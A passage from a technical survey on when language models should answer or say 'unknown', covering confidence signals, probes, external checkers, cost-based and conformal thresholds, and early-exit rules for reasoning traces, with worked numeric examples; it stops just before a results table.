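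The same approach can improve stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model give its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, then averages all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digit the model writes. On questions similar to those in training, fine-tuning for calibration raised the AUROC of this signal from 0.84 to 0.88.

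### Probes on hidden states

While processing each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. Training one requires access to the model's internals and a set of its answers labeled right or wrong. Once trained, the probe takes almost no compute to run.

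On Gemma 3 4B, probes did better than the model's stated confidence at every position that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried. AUROC ranged from 0.62 for the first layer to 0.84 for a middle one, compared with 0.70 for token entropy. (The paper also reports 0.999 for self-consistency, but it appears to have counted how many of ten samples were correct, which a running system can't do.)

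Probes may also work very early. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained them on the hidden state after the first reasoning step. They scored 0.79 for Qwen2.5-3B, nearly as good as using the full trace, and 0.69 for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. An early signal could save most of the computation in an attempt that would fail, but the Qwen result comes from only 89 examples.

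Probes may detect hard questions rather than errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its probes had an AUROC of 0.81 on both, which fell to 0.73 and 0.72 after controls. A classifier that used only features of the text reached 0.78 and 0.77, and adding the probe's score raised this by about 0.04, so access to hidden states helped little on these models.

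*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that, early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predicting correctness across questions after accounting for difficulty. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This matters for abstention because a rule that mostly detects difficulty will also withhold right answers to hard questions, which may be the answers the user most needs.

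### Stable, confident and wrong

If a model has firmly learned the wrong year, it gives that year a high token probability, repeats it in every sample and states 95% confidence in it. It will probably also rate the answer as true. A probe is a partial exception because its training labels come from outside the model, but it can detect such errors only if they differ from correct answers in the hidden states. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) uses its title as the term for errors that are "locally stable, internally coherent, and confidently wrong".

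One might hope that these errors are fragile inside the model, so that a small disturbance would reveal them. Okutomi tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adding a little random noise to the numbers that represent the input, 40 times per question. The measure was how far the hidden state *h* moved relative to the change in the input *e*:

$$S = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{noisy}} - h_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert e_{\text{noisy}} - e_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

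In the final layer, S was higher for confident errors than for confident right answers by only 2.2% for Llama, 6.1% for DeepSeek and 0.4% for Qwen. If confident errors were fragile, the difference would be clear. The 95% intervals for Llama and Qwen were within Okutomi's ±10% margin. DeepSeek's reached 13.2%, so that result is inconclusive.

Okutomi seems to have sorted the questions for this test using answers from a fourth model, gpt-4.1-mini, which produced all the forced-answer logs. If so, the noise test shows how three models process questions that another model got wrong, which is much weaker evidence about their own errors. Adding random noise is also different from rewording the question.

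gpt-4.1-mini answered 532 yes-or-no questions and stated its confidence each time. When it had to answer, it got 36.1% wrong, and on 21.1% of all questions it was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8. A confidence cutoff of 0.8 would therefore have let through 58% of the errors.

Okutomi then let the model abstain. A cautious prompt and a self-critical prompt each removed more right answers than wrong ones. The cautious prompt cut confident errors from 21.1% of questions to 2.8%. It reduced all wrong answers by 25 points, from 36.1% to 10.9%, but reduced right answers by 32 points, from 63.9% to 31.8%. The self-critical prompt reduced wrong answers by 17.5 points and right answers by 25 points.

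A stricter gate blocked an answer whenever the model reported a problem, such as a dependence on private data or an answer that changed after critique. It let through answers to half of the held-out questions, but only 49.7% of them were right, which is about the rate of random guessing on yes-or-no questions and lower than the 63.3% with no gate. Also requiring a stated confidence of at least 0.75 raised selective accuracy to 80.0% but cut coverage to 13.4%.

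A model can be confidently wrong even when it has the relevant knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Trust Me, I’m Wrong*, describe cases where a model consistently answers a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt. Rewording the question could expose these errors, while sampling the changed prompt again might not. Models can also give confident answers to unanswerable questions. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a deployed on-device model confidently invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as a property of something that doesn't exist.

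### Checking against something outside the model

A test suite can run a program the model wrote, and a solver can check whether an answer satisfies a set of constraints. Neither depends on how sure the model is. Both usually return pass or fail rather than a score, so their usefulness depends on how many wrong answers pass and how many right ones fail.

Microsoft's *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's work while the model is still reasoning. The software periodically copies the reasoning trace and has the model write its current state in a fixed format. A checker tests that state while the original trace continues. If the check fails, the software discards the reasoning after the point where it made the copy, adds feedback and resumes. After five failed corrections, it returns "No solution", its version of "unknown".

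What it verifies depends on the task:

- In a maze, Python code checks that each move is legal and that the count of turns is right.
- In the Game of 24, the code checks that an expression uses each of four numbers once and equals 24.
- For logic puzzles and maps, the Z3 solver looks for contradictions with the stated constraints.
- For programs and specifications in the Lean language, the compiler checks only that they compile.

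In the February 2026 abstract, Bhat, Chanda and colleagues claim a gain of 10 percentage points for interwhen over test-time scaling methods, which use extra computation, for example to generate several answers. In the later version, the gain depends on the task. With Qwen3-30B, interwhen beat choosing the best of four answers by 9 to 15 points on mazes, maps and the two Lean tasks. It was slightly behind on the Game of 24 and standard logic puzzles, and 4.6 points behind on the hardest logic puzzles. Interwhen used far fewer tokens, but the comparison is uneven because another copy of the model judged the four answers, while interwhen had a solver or a compiler.

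The same abstract claims "100% soundness". This means that every answer the system returns passes the checks it was given, but the answer can still be wrong. A program can compile and do the wrong thing, and interwhen raised accuracy on Lean programs from 56.1% to just 71.6%. When Bhat and colleagues checked only final answers on the maze task, accuracy was 88.8%, almost the same as with no check, and token use didn't rise. The checker must have passed nearly every wrong answer, because otherwise the model would have tried again and used more tokens.

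The guarantee also assumes that the software reads the state correctly. In about 12,000 maze states, it extracted 5 wrong values and missed 15. These errors are rare, but when a value is missed, the checker abstains and the model continues, so that step goes unchecked.

Soundness also doesn't limit how many answers are lost, because a system that returned "No solution" to everything would be perfectly sound. With interwhen, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose on all seven datasets even though "No solution" earned no credit, because the feedback helped the model correct itself. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were wrong answers and how many were abstentions. On AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, the strictest checks raised safety from 48.8% to 72.3% but lowered helpfulness on tasks the agent could safely complete from 98.2% to 89.3%.

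No solver can check the answers to most factual questions. A retrieved document can be used instead, but something still has to judge whether it supports the answer. The document may also be wrong or, as in Hintsanen's test, contradict another document.

A precise check is the best place to start when one exists. For open questions, combining a few samples with the model's stated confidence seems to give the best results for the compute used, at least for reasoning models, and it doesn't require access to token probabilities. The AUROC values below come from different models and questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

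| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | AUROC found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.70 on Gemma 3 4B | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about facts |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities for some versions | One generation per extra sample, plus comparisons | 0.71 to 0.79 on mathematics; 0.46 to 0.70 for semantic entropy on two other datasets | Repeated errors pass, and varied right answers may fail |
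| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | 0.55 to 0.60 on Gemma and multimodal models; 0.71 for one answer from reasoning models | Often near the maximum for every answer |
| Agreement plus stated confidence | Text | One generation per extra sample | 0.84 to 0.88 on mathematics | Confident, repeated errors pass |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call | 0.37 to 0.71 | The model may endorse its own error |
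| Probe | Hidden states and labeled answers | Training once, then almost none | 0.62 to 0.84 | May detect hard questions rather than errors |
| Outside checker | A test suite, solver or trusted source | Building and running the check | Usually pass or fail | Misses whatever the check doesn't cover |

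## Setting the threshold between answering and "unknown"

A confidence signal becomes a rule when someone picks a cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, "unknown" is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −*w*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero, and therefore better than "unknown", when

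$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −*w* and "unknown" 0, the system should answer when *p*, the probability that its answer is correct, is above *w*/(1 + *w*). This threshold is 50% for *w* = 1, 75% for *w* = 3 and 90% for *w* = 9. A wrapper can apply it in code, even if the model wouldn't follow a threshold given in its prompt. "Unknown" may also have a value other than 0, since the user might lose time looking up the answer. If that value is *u*, the threshold becomes (*w* + *u*)/(1 + *w*), so with *w* = 3 and *u* = −0.2 the system should answer whenever *p* is above 70%.

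### Five confidence bands

In this invented example, a signal sorts 1,000 questions into five bands of 200. The last two columns give the total score from answering every question in a band.

| Chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Score at *w* = 1 | Score at *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 10 | +180 | +160 |
| 85% | 170 | 30 | +140 | +80 |
| 65% | 130 | 70 | +60 | −80 |
| 40% | 80 | 120 | −40 | −280 |
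| 15% | 30 | 170 | −140 | −480 |
| All questions | 600 | 400 | +200 | −600 |

At *w* = 1 the system should answer in the top three bands, which gives 490 right answers, 110 wrong ones and a score of 380. At *w* = 3 it should answer only in the top two, which gives 360 right answers, 40 wrong ones and a score of 240.

Unlike the looser rule, the stricter one withholds answers in the 65% band. This loses 130 right answers and avoids only 70 wrong ones, but the stricter rule is still better at *w* = 3, because those 70 errors would subtract 210 points.

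All of this assumes the confidence numbers are accurate. Suppose the model reports 99%, 95%, 85%, 70% and 55% for the same five bands. At *w* = 1, every band is above the 50% threshold, so the system answers everything and scores 200 instead of 380. At *w* = 3, the system answers the band whose true accuracy is 65% because its reported confidence is 85%, and the score falls from 240 to 160.

The bands are still in the right order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A developer with labeled questions could repair the rule by measuring how often the answers in each band are right, or for *w* = 3 by moving the cutoff to a reported 90%. Neither repair works for a signal that gives nearly every answer the same number, as Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence did, because the system can then only answer nearly everything or nearly nothing.

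### Choosing an error rate instead of a cost

People often can't say what *w* is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it's hard to quantify how bad a mistake or a handover is. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) traces this objection to earlier work by El-Yaniv and Wiener, who studied the trade-off between error and coverage without assigning penalties. In this approach, the developer picks a tolerable error rate and looks for the cutoff that lets the model answer the most questions without exceeding it.

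Setting a limit on the error rate still implies a penalty for wrong answers, though the person setting it may not notice. In the example, a 10% limit on selective error means answering only in the top two bands, where 40 of the 400 answers are wrong. That cutoff gives the best score only if the penalty, *w*, is between about 1.9 and 5.7.

The error rate depends on whether it is measured over answered questions or all questions. If a system answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, its error rate is 10% over answered questions (the selective error) and 4% over all questions. Abstaining more can't raise the rate over all questions, whichever answers the system withholds, but it lowers selective error only if the withheld answers are wrong more often than the ones that remain.

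### How many labeled questions it takes

A cutoff can do well on a calibration set by luck. Suppose it lets through 59 answers and all of them are right. If the true selective error were 5%, this would happen with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most 5%. With 58 answers the probability is 5.1%, slightly too high to support that claim. Claiming a rate of at most 1% with the same confidence requires 299 answers, all of them right, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%.

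These numbers count only answered questions, so a rule with 40% coverage needs about 148 labeled questions to produce 59 answers and about 750 to produce 299. If one answer is wrong, showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 93 answers instead of 59. Even a rule with a true selective error of 2% usually fails the 59-answer test, because it gets 59 in a row right only about 30% of the time.

### Selective classification with a guarantee

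Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm extends this arithmetic to any number of errors. If *k* of *m* answers are wrong, the upper bound *b* on the true selective error solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With *k* = 0 and δ = 0.05, this gives the 59 and 299 above.

The algorithm sorts the calibration questions by confidence and tries a cutoff in the middle. If the bound at that cutoff is below the target, it tries a lower cutoff, which would answer more questions. If not, it tries a higher one. It keeps halving the range, so 5,000 questions take 13 steps. Each cutoff tested is another chance for a bound to come out too low by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps.

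Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a method for setting the threshold on image classifiers, with each error limit meant to hold at 99.9% confidence. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. With a 25% limit on the error rate among the images it answered, the model could answer 96% of images. That share fell to 65% at a 10% limit, 49% at 5% and 26% at 2%. The error rate on new images stayed below the limit each time.

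The search relies on selective error falling as the cutoff rises, but error can also rise. If a model's most confident answer is wrong and its other three are right, raising the cutoff removes the right answers one by one, and selective error goes from 25% to 33%, 50% and finally 100%. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the search can therefore finish without meeting its target.

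### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, avoid the difficulty by controlling an average loss that can't rise as the rule gets stricter. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The average loss is thus the overall rate of wrong answers. With *n* calibration questions and a target α, the procedure is to count the wrong answers that each cutoff would let through and choose the lowest cutoff at which

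$$\frac{\text{wrong answers} + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

If no cutoff qualifies, the system never answers.

The added 1 stands for the next question, which the procedure counts as an error in advance. If the cutoff were instead chosen with the next question's actual result included, at most a share α of all *n* + 1 questions would get wrong answers. Under exchangeability, the next question is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its chance of getting a wrong answer would be at most α. The actual cutoff is at least as strict, because it counts the next question as an error whatever the result, and a stricter cutoff can't increase the loss. This last step fails for selective error, which can rise as the cutoff gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for losses that can rise and fall, the procedure can miss its target by almost any amount.

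If the 1,000 invented questions are the calibration set and α is 5%, answering in the top two bands gives 41/1,001, or 4.1%, which is below α. Adding the 65% band gives 111/1,001, or 11.1%, which is above it. The system therefore answers only in the top two bands, where its selective error is 10%. A user told "at most 5% errors" could easily think that 95% of the answers are right.

### Learn then Test

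Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, had already found a way to handle selective error, by treating each cutoff as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate cutoffs from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the hypothesis is that its true selective error exceeds the target.
2. Calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors among the answered questions if the true rate were exactly the target. This is the p-value.
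3. Start with the strictest cutoff and continue as long as the p-value is at most δ. Stop at the first failure and use the last cutoff that passed.

The developer can test each cutoff at the full δ because the order is fixed and testing stops at the first failure. Otherwise the developer would have to divide δ by the number of cutoffs, which would make each test much harder to pass.

Suppose the target in the five-band example is 10% selective error and δ is 5%. The top band has 10 errors in 200 answers. If the true error rate were 10%, a result this good would occur only 0.8% of the time, so the band passes. The top two bands together have 40 errors in 400 answers, which is exactly 10%. At a true rate of 10%, a result this good would occur more than half the time, so the test fails and the system may answer only in the top band.

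Coverage falls from 40% to 20%, and the system loses 170 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. This loss is necessary to be confident that the system meets the limit beyond a single set of questions. A larger calibration set would help if the true error rate for the top two bands is slightly below 10%, but not if it is exactly 10%.

Conformal risk control meets its target on average across the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so a particular set can produce a cutoff that is too loose. *Learn then Test* limits the chance of such a cutoff to δ.

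### A test on Gemini Pro

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to Gemini Pro, now an old model. The model answered each question once, then produced ten more answers with some randomness. The first signal was how many of the ten the model judged to match its original answer. The second, the expected match count, used the model's probabilities for the tokens "1", "2" and so on to get a finer number. The third was the log-probability of the original answer.

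The table shows some results with the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences (puzzles about when someone could have gone somewhere) and 800 for TriviaQA (trivia). Selective error is calculated from the reported average error and abstention rates.

| Questions and target | Signal | Coverage | Wrong, of all questions | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 67% | 3.5% | 5% |
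| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 39% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 88% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | None answered |

Every row meets its target, but some rules are much more useful than others. On Temporal Sequences, the model answered far more questions with the better signal and got a smaller share of them wrong. With the expected match count on TriviaQA, tightening the target from 20% to 10% removed about 7 wrong answers and 47 right ones per 100 questions. Selective error, the share of answered questions that were wrong, rose. The model met the tighter target by answering fewer questions, which random abstention could also have done.

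With the match count as the signal, the model abstained on every TriviaQA question at the 10% target. The match count takes only whole numbers from 0 to 10, so if too many answers with ten matches are wrong, the only stricter cutoff is never to answer. All three signals also led to total abstention when the calibration set had only 10 or 15 questions and the target was 5%. This was unavoidable because the added 1 alone contributes 1/11 or 1/16, both above 5%.

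With the full calibration sets, the conformal correction made almost no difference. On Temporal Sequences with a 5% error target, choosing the lowest cutoff with at most 5% calibration errors gave a test error of 3.6% using the expected match count, compared with 3.5% for the conformal rule. With 10 calibration questions, the simple method's test error was 7.9%. The correction therefore mattered most when labels were scarce, which is also when it was most likely to stop the system from answering.

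### Targeting selective error directly

Several later methods guarantee a limit on the error rate among answered questions, which is the rate most users would care about. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) targets this rate, whereas the earlier bound limits the rate of wrong answers among all questions. *COIN* (2025) applies the binomial bound above to question answering, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also uses confidence intervals to find the most permissive cutoff that meets the target.

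*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) rewrites the limit on wrong answers as a sum. If at most 10% of answers may be wrong, each wrong answer adds 0.9, each right answer subtracts 0.1, and the average must be at most zero. The sum can rise or fall as the threshold changes, so the standard conformal theorem doesn't cover it, and the paper's guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a guarantee for finite samples by adding a safety margin for how much the chosen threshold can shift. This guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets, and only if the margin is valid.

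No method can avoid a certain amount of abstention. If the model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the target for selective error is α, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that the system must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them, because even a perfect signal has to withhold enough wrong answers to reach the target. On a task of finding names in text, a model with 72 billion parameters was wrong 24% of the time, so a 10% target requires at least 15.6% abstention. A model with 3 billion parameters was wrong 42% of the time and needs at least 35.6%. In the five-band example the minimum is 33%, while the actual rule abstains on 60%. A perfect signal would have kept all 600 right answers at the same 10% selective error, so the imperfect signal costs 240 of them. A developer can do this calculation before building anything,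 and if the minimum is already too high, only a better model or an easier target will help.

Adding a second attempt can recover some coverage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) studies models that grade other models' answers. Its method uses two cutoffs and sends uncertain cases to another mode of evaluation before abstaining. This gave higher coverage than abstaining immediately, and the observed error stayed within the target in every configuration. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that conformal risk control leaves part of the allowed error unused, and explains how to use it.

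### What the guarantee leaves open

A system that never answers satisfies any limit on the overall rate of wrong answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note this and therefore look for the lowest abstention rate within the limit, but even that rate may be high. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes requiring both a minimum coverage and a maximum selective error, each at a stated confidence. *Learn then Test* can handle such a pair by testing both conditions at each cutoff and using the larger p-value. If no cutoff passes, the developer learns that the signal isn't good enough, instead of deploying a system that says "unknown" to nearly everything.

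The guarantees also apply only on average across questions. Suppose a model gives 18 wrong answers to 900 routine questions and 32 wrong answers to 100 questions about minor politicians. Its overall error rate is 5%, but its error rate on the politician questions is 32%. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) lists this among its limitations: its guarantees may not hold for a particular type of input. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) controls risk by group, but separate guarantees need more labels. If there are no errors and the groups share no data, certifying a 5% error rate in each of ten groups takes 590 answered questions, compared with 59 for a single overall guarantee.

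Exchangeability is hard to maintain because it must hold for the whole system, not just the questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that the assumption breaks if the model or its method of computing confidence changes after calibration, even if the questions stay the same. If the cutoff was calibrated for a single check, checking it repeatedly during reasoning gives a wrong answer extra chances to pass.

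Calibration can also fail when a model sees other agents' answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models answering alone so that their sets of candidate answers would include the right one 90% of the time. That rate fell to 74% when the models saw other agents unanimously give a wrong answer.

This can't be detected from the mathematics, but it sometimes shows in the outputs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) moved calibrated models to different datasets in 12 tests. In every test, at least 96% of the inputs had no candidate answer that passed the cutoff, an outcome that should have been rare. In a system that returns "unknown", a jump in the abstention rate could be a similar warning. But it would miss the more dangerous kind of change, which makes the model more confident in wrong answers.

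Finally, a guarantee depends on how accurate the labels in the calibration set are. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the model to grade answers on Temporal Sequences, and allowed for the true error rate being up to 5 percentage points above the measured one, a margin as large as their stricter target.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured how unreliable correctness labels affect abstention in systems that turn a question into a database query. Benchmarks usually mark a query as right if it returns the expected result on one supplied database, but a query with a different meaning can return the same result by coincidence. Liu and colleagues used these labels to calibrate an abstention rule with a 10% limit on the overall rate of wrong answers. Two database experts then judged the answers without seeing the labels, and found overall wrong-answer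 rates of 20.0% and 17.2% for two models.

The experts still often disagreed with the stricter marking, which tested answers on several databases. They rejected 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed, and only about 37% and 36% of those that failed. Many of the failures came from ambiguous questions or suspected mistakes in the benchmark's reference queries. A developer who calibrated on the stricter labels could withhold good answers because the reference queries were wrong.

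## Ending the reasoning once the answer has settled

A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens before it gives an answer that a threshold could accept or reject. Often the model could have answered correctly much earlier, and researchers call the reasoning beyond that point overthinking. Overthinking adds delay and expense, and it sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. An early-exit rule is meant to end the reasoning once the answer has settled.

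### How much reasoning comes after the answer

Accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Hard questions produce both long reasoning traces and wrong answers, so this pattern doesn't show that length causes errors. Better evidence comes from cutting a single trace at several points and making the model answer from each partial trace.

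*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across the five models it tested, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached the answer it eventually gave. *DyCon* (2026) instead reports when the correct answer first appears in the trace, as judged by another model. The median was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed during reasoning on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Both figures depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Counting every change, however brief, the answer changed on 81% of math problems with numeric answers, 41% of multiple-choice questions and 2% of tasks that only required choosing a tool. Skipping the reasoning altogether would probably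 do a lot of harm in math but little in choosing a tool.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from continuing to reason. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, they generated 16 traces per question with each of six models, cut each trace about every 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy fell 9.0 percentage points from that peak by the end of the trace.

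Wasting a larger share of tokens didn't always mean losing more accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 79% of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 61% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17.0 points.

Some of this fall is probably an artifact of picking the best of many noisy estimates. Suppose the true chance of a right answer is 50% at each of 30 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would typically score about 75%, so accuracy would seem to fall by about 25 points even though the true chance stayed the same. The effect is much smaller on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

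In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of overthinking after a model reaches a right answer: verbose overthinking, which keeps the answer, and harmful overthinking, which ends in a wrong one. In their tests of models that take images as well as text, harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. Some of the early right answers may have been lucky guesses, but guesses should succeed more often on multiple-choice questions, where the rate was lower. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, though a system in use has no way to identify that answer.

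### Pausing to ask for an answer

Most early-exit rules use roughly the same procedure:

1. The model reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, such as 512 tokens or the word "Wait".
2. The software copies the trace, adds the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Final answer:", and has the model write a short provisional answer.
3. A scoring rule rates that answer, for example by its token probabilities or by whether it matches the previous one.
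4. If the score passes the cutoff, the system returns the provisional answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues the original trace.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B is asked how old Allen will be in ten years if Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The correct answer is 109, and the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens.

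| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that exits when two answers in a row agree would stop at 128 tokens and return 99, which is Allen's age now. Requiring three in a row gives the right answer, but only at 1,024 tokens. The seven provisional answers also use tokens, so the net saving is fewer than ten. Cutting the trace at 512 would give the right answer and halve the number of tokens, but nobody could know in advance that 512 was enough for this question.

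### What triggers the exit

DEER, the method in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait". As *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) explains, DEER averages the highest token probability from each position in that answer and ends the reasoning if the average passes a cutoff. In one of DEER's examples, the model finds the right answer in its first step, and DEER stops there. With full reasoning, the model tries another approach, gets a different result and keeps checking without giving a final answer.

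A confidence cutoff works badly if the model is confident too early, as Qwen3 models tend to be according to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026). For these models, DEER therefore stops the reasoning only if the model also produces its end-of-reasoning marker after the trial answer. On MATH-500, stopping on that marker alone gave higher accuracy than stopping on confidence alone.

ESTAR tries to predict whether the answer is stable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ESTAR*, trained a small classifier on how the probabilities of the possible answers change, how often the leading answer switches and how fast confidence rises. It estimates the chance that stopping now would give the same answer as the full trace, and the system exits when this reaches 0.9. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

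| Questions | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, early exit | Reasoning tokens, full | Reasoning tokens, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medicine) | 77.5% | 76.8% | 2,412 | 549 |
| JAMA (medicine) | 57.5% | 56.6% | 2,423 | 419 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 60.1% | 59.5% | 3,882 | 1,695 |
| MATH-500 | 94.0% | 93.2% | 3,951 | 2,019 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 70.0% | 66.7% | 6,123 | 3,045 |

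AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop there is one problem. The savings on GPQA-Diamond are encouraging because the classifier's training data didn't include it. In another version, Wang and colleagues trained the model to propose stopping points, which the classifier checks. Across four datasets, the average trace fell from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, and accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%.

Datta and colleagues use a probe on the model's hidden state to predict, after each sentence of reasoning, whether the answer the model would give now matches the one it will give at the end. The system therefore doesn't have to force an answer until it stops the reasoning. On Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%, while saving 1,000 tokens on numeric problems lowered it by about 4%. A single probe trained on all the tasks did about as well as separate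 probes. However, the method was compared only with stopping at random, so the results don't show whether it is better than a fixed token limit.

Thought Calibration, a 2025 method by Wu and colleagues, also uses probes on hidden states. Dong and colleagues explain that it sets the probes' cutoff with *Learn then Test*, the procedure for certifying a cutoff on labeled questions. They tested a simple rule of this kind on Qwen3-8B, allowing it to lose at most 5% of questions. A question is lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but doesn't when it stops early. The rule saved 14% of tokens on MATH-500 and 19% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Its probe had an AUROC of only 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, so a better probe might save more.

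### Stopping a vote early

A system that takes a majority vote can also stop early, by drawing fewer answers. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks after each answer whether the leader is likely to stay ahead. Let the leading answer have *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂. If every split between the two was equally plausible at the start, the probability that the model really favors the leader is

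$$\sum_{j=0}^{v_1} \binom{v_1+v_2+1}{j} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{v_1+v_2+1}$$

Suppose the cutoff is 95% and the system may draw up to ten answers about when the minor politician took office. After three answers of 1931, the probability is 93.8%, so the system draws another. If that is also 1931, the probability rises to 96.9% and the vote ends six answers early. If one of the first four answers is 1934 instead, the vote can't end until 1931 leads by six to one, when the probability is 96.5%.

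A sequential probability ratio test, a much older method from statistics, compares two hypotheses fixed in advance. For example, the chance that a new sample repeats the first answer might be 80% or 50%. Each repeat multiplies the evidence for 80% by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each answer that differs from the first multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With error rates of 5%, sampling stops when the product reaches 19 or falls to 1/19. This takes seven repeats or four differing answers in a row. The second outcome means no answer clearly dominates, which a designer could treat as a reason to abstain.

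Both methods only estimate which answer the model gives most often, so when the model has firmly learned a wrong answer, voting stops as early as the rule allows.

### What each check costs

Papers on early exit usually compare a stopping rule with letting the model finish. Dong and colleagues point out that this omits the simplest alternative, cutting off the reasoning on every question after the same number of tokens. They compared this fixed limit with LearnStop, a classifier that combines confidence, agreement between provisional answers, the tokens used so far and the frequency of words like "wait". They also tested rules that use a single signal, including a confidence score like DEER's. They required 95% confidence that each rule would lose at most 5% of questions.

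Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, LearnStop saved an average of 22.7% of tokens, and the fixed limit saved 20.5%. The table shows some results for Qwen3-8B.

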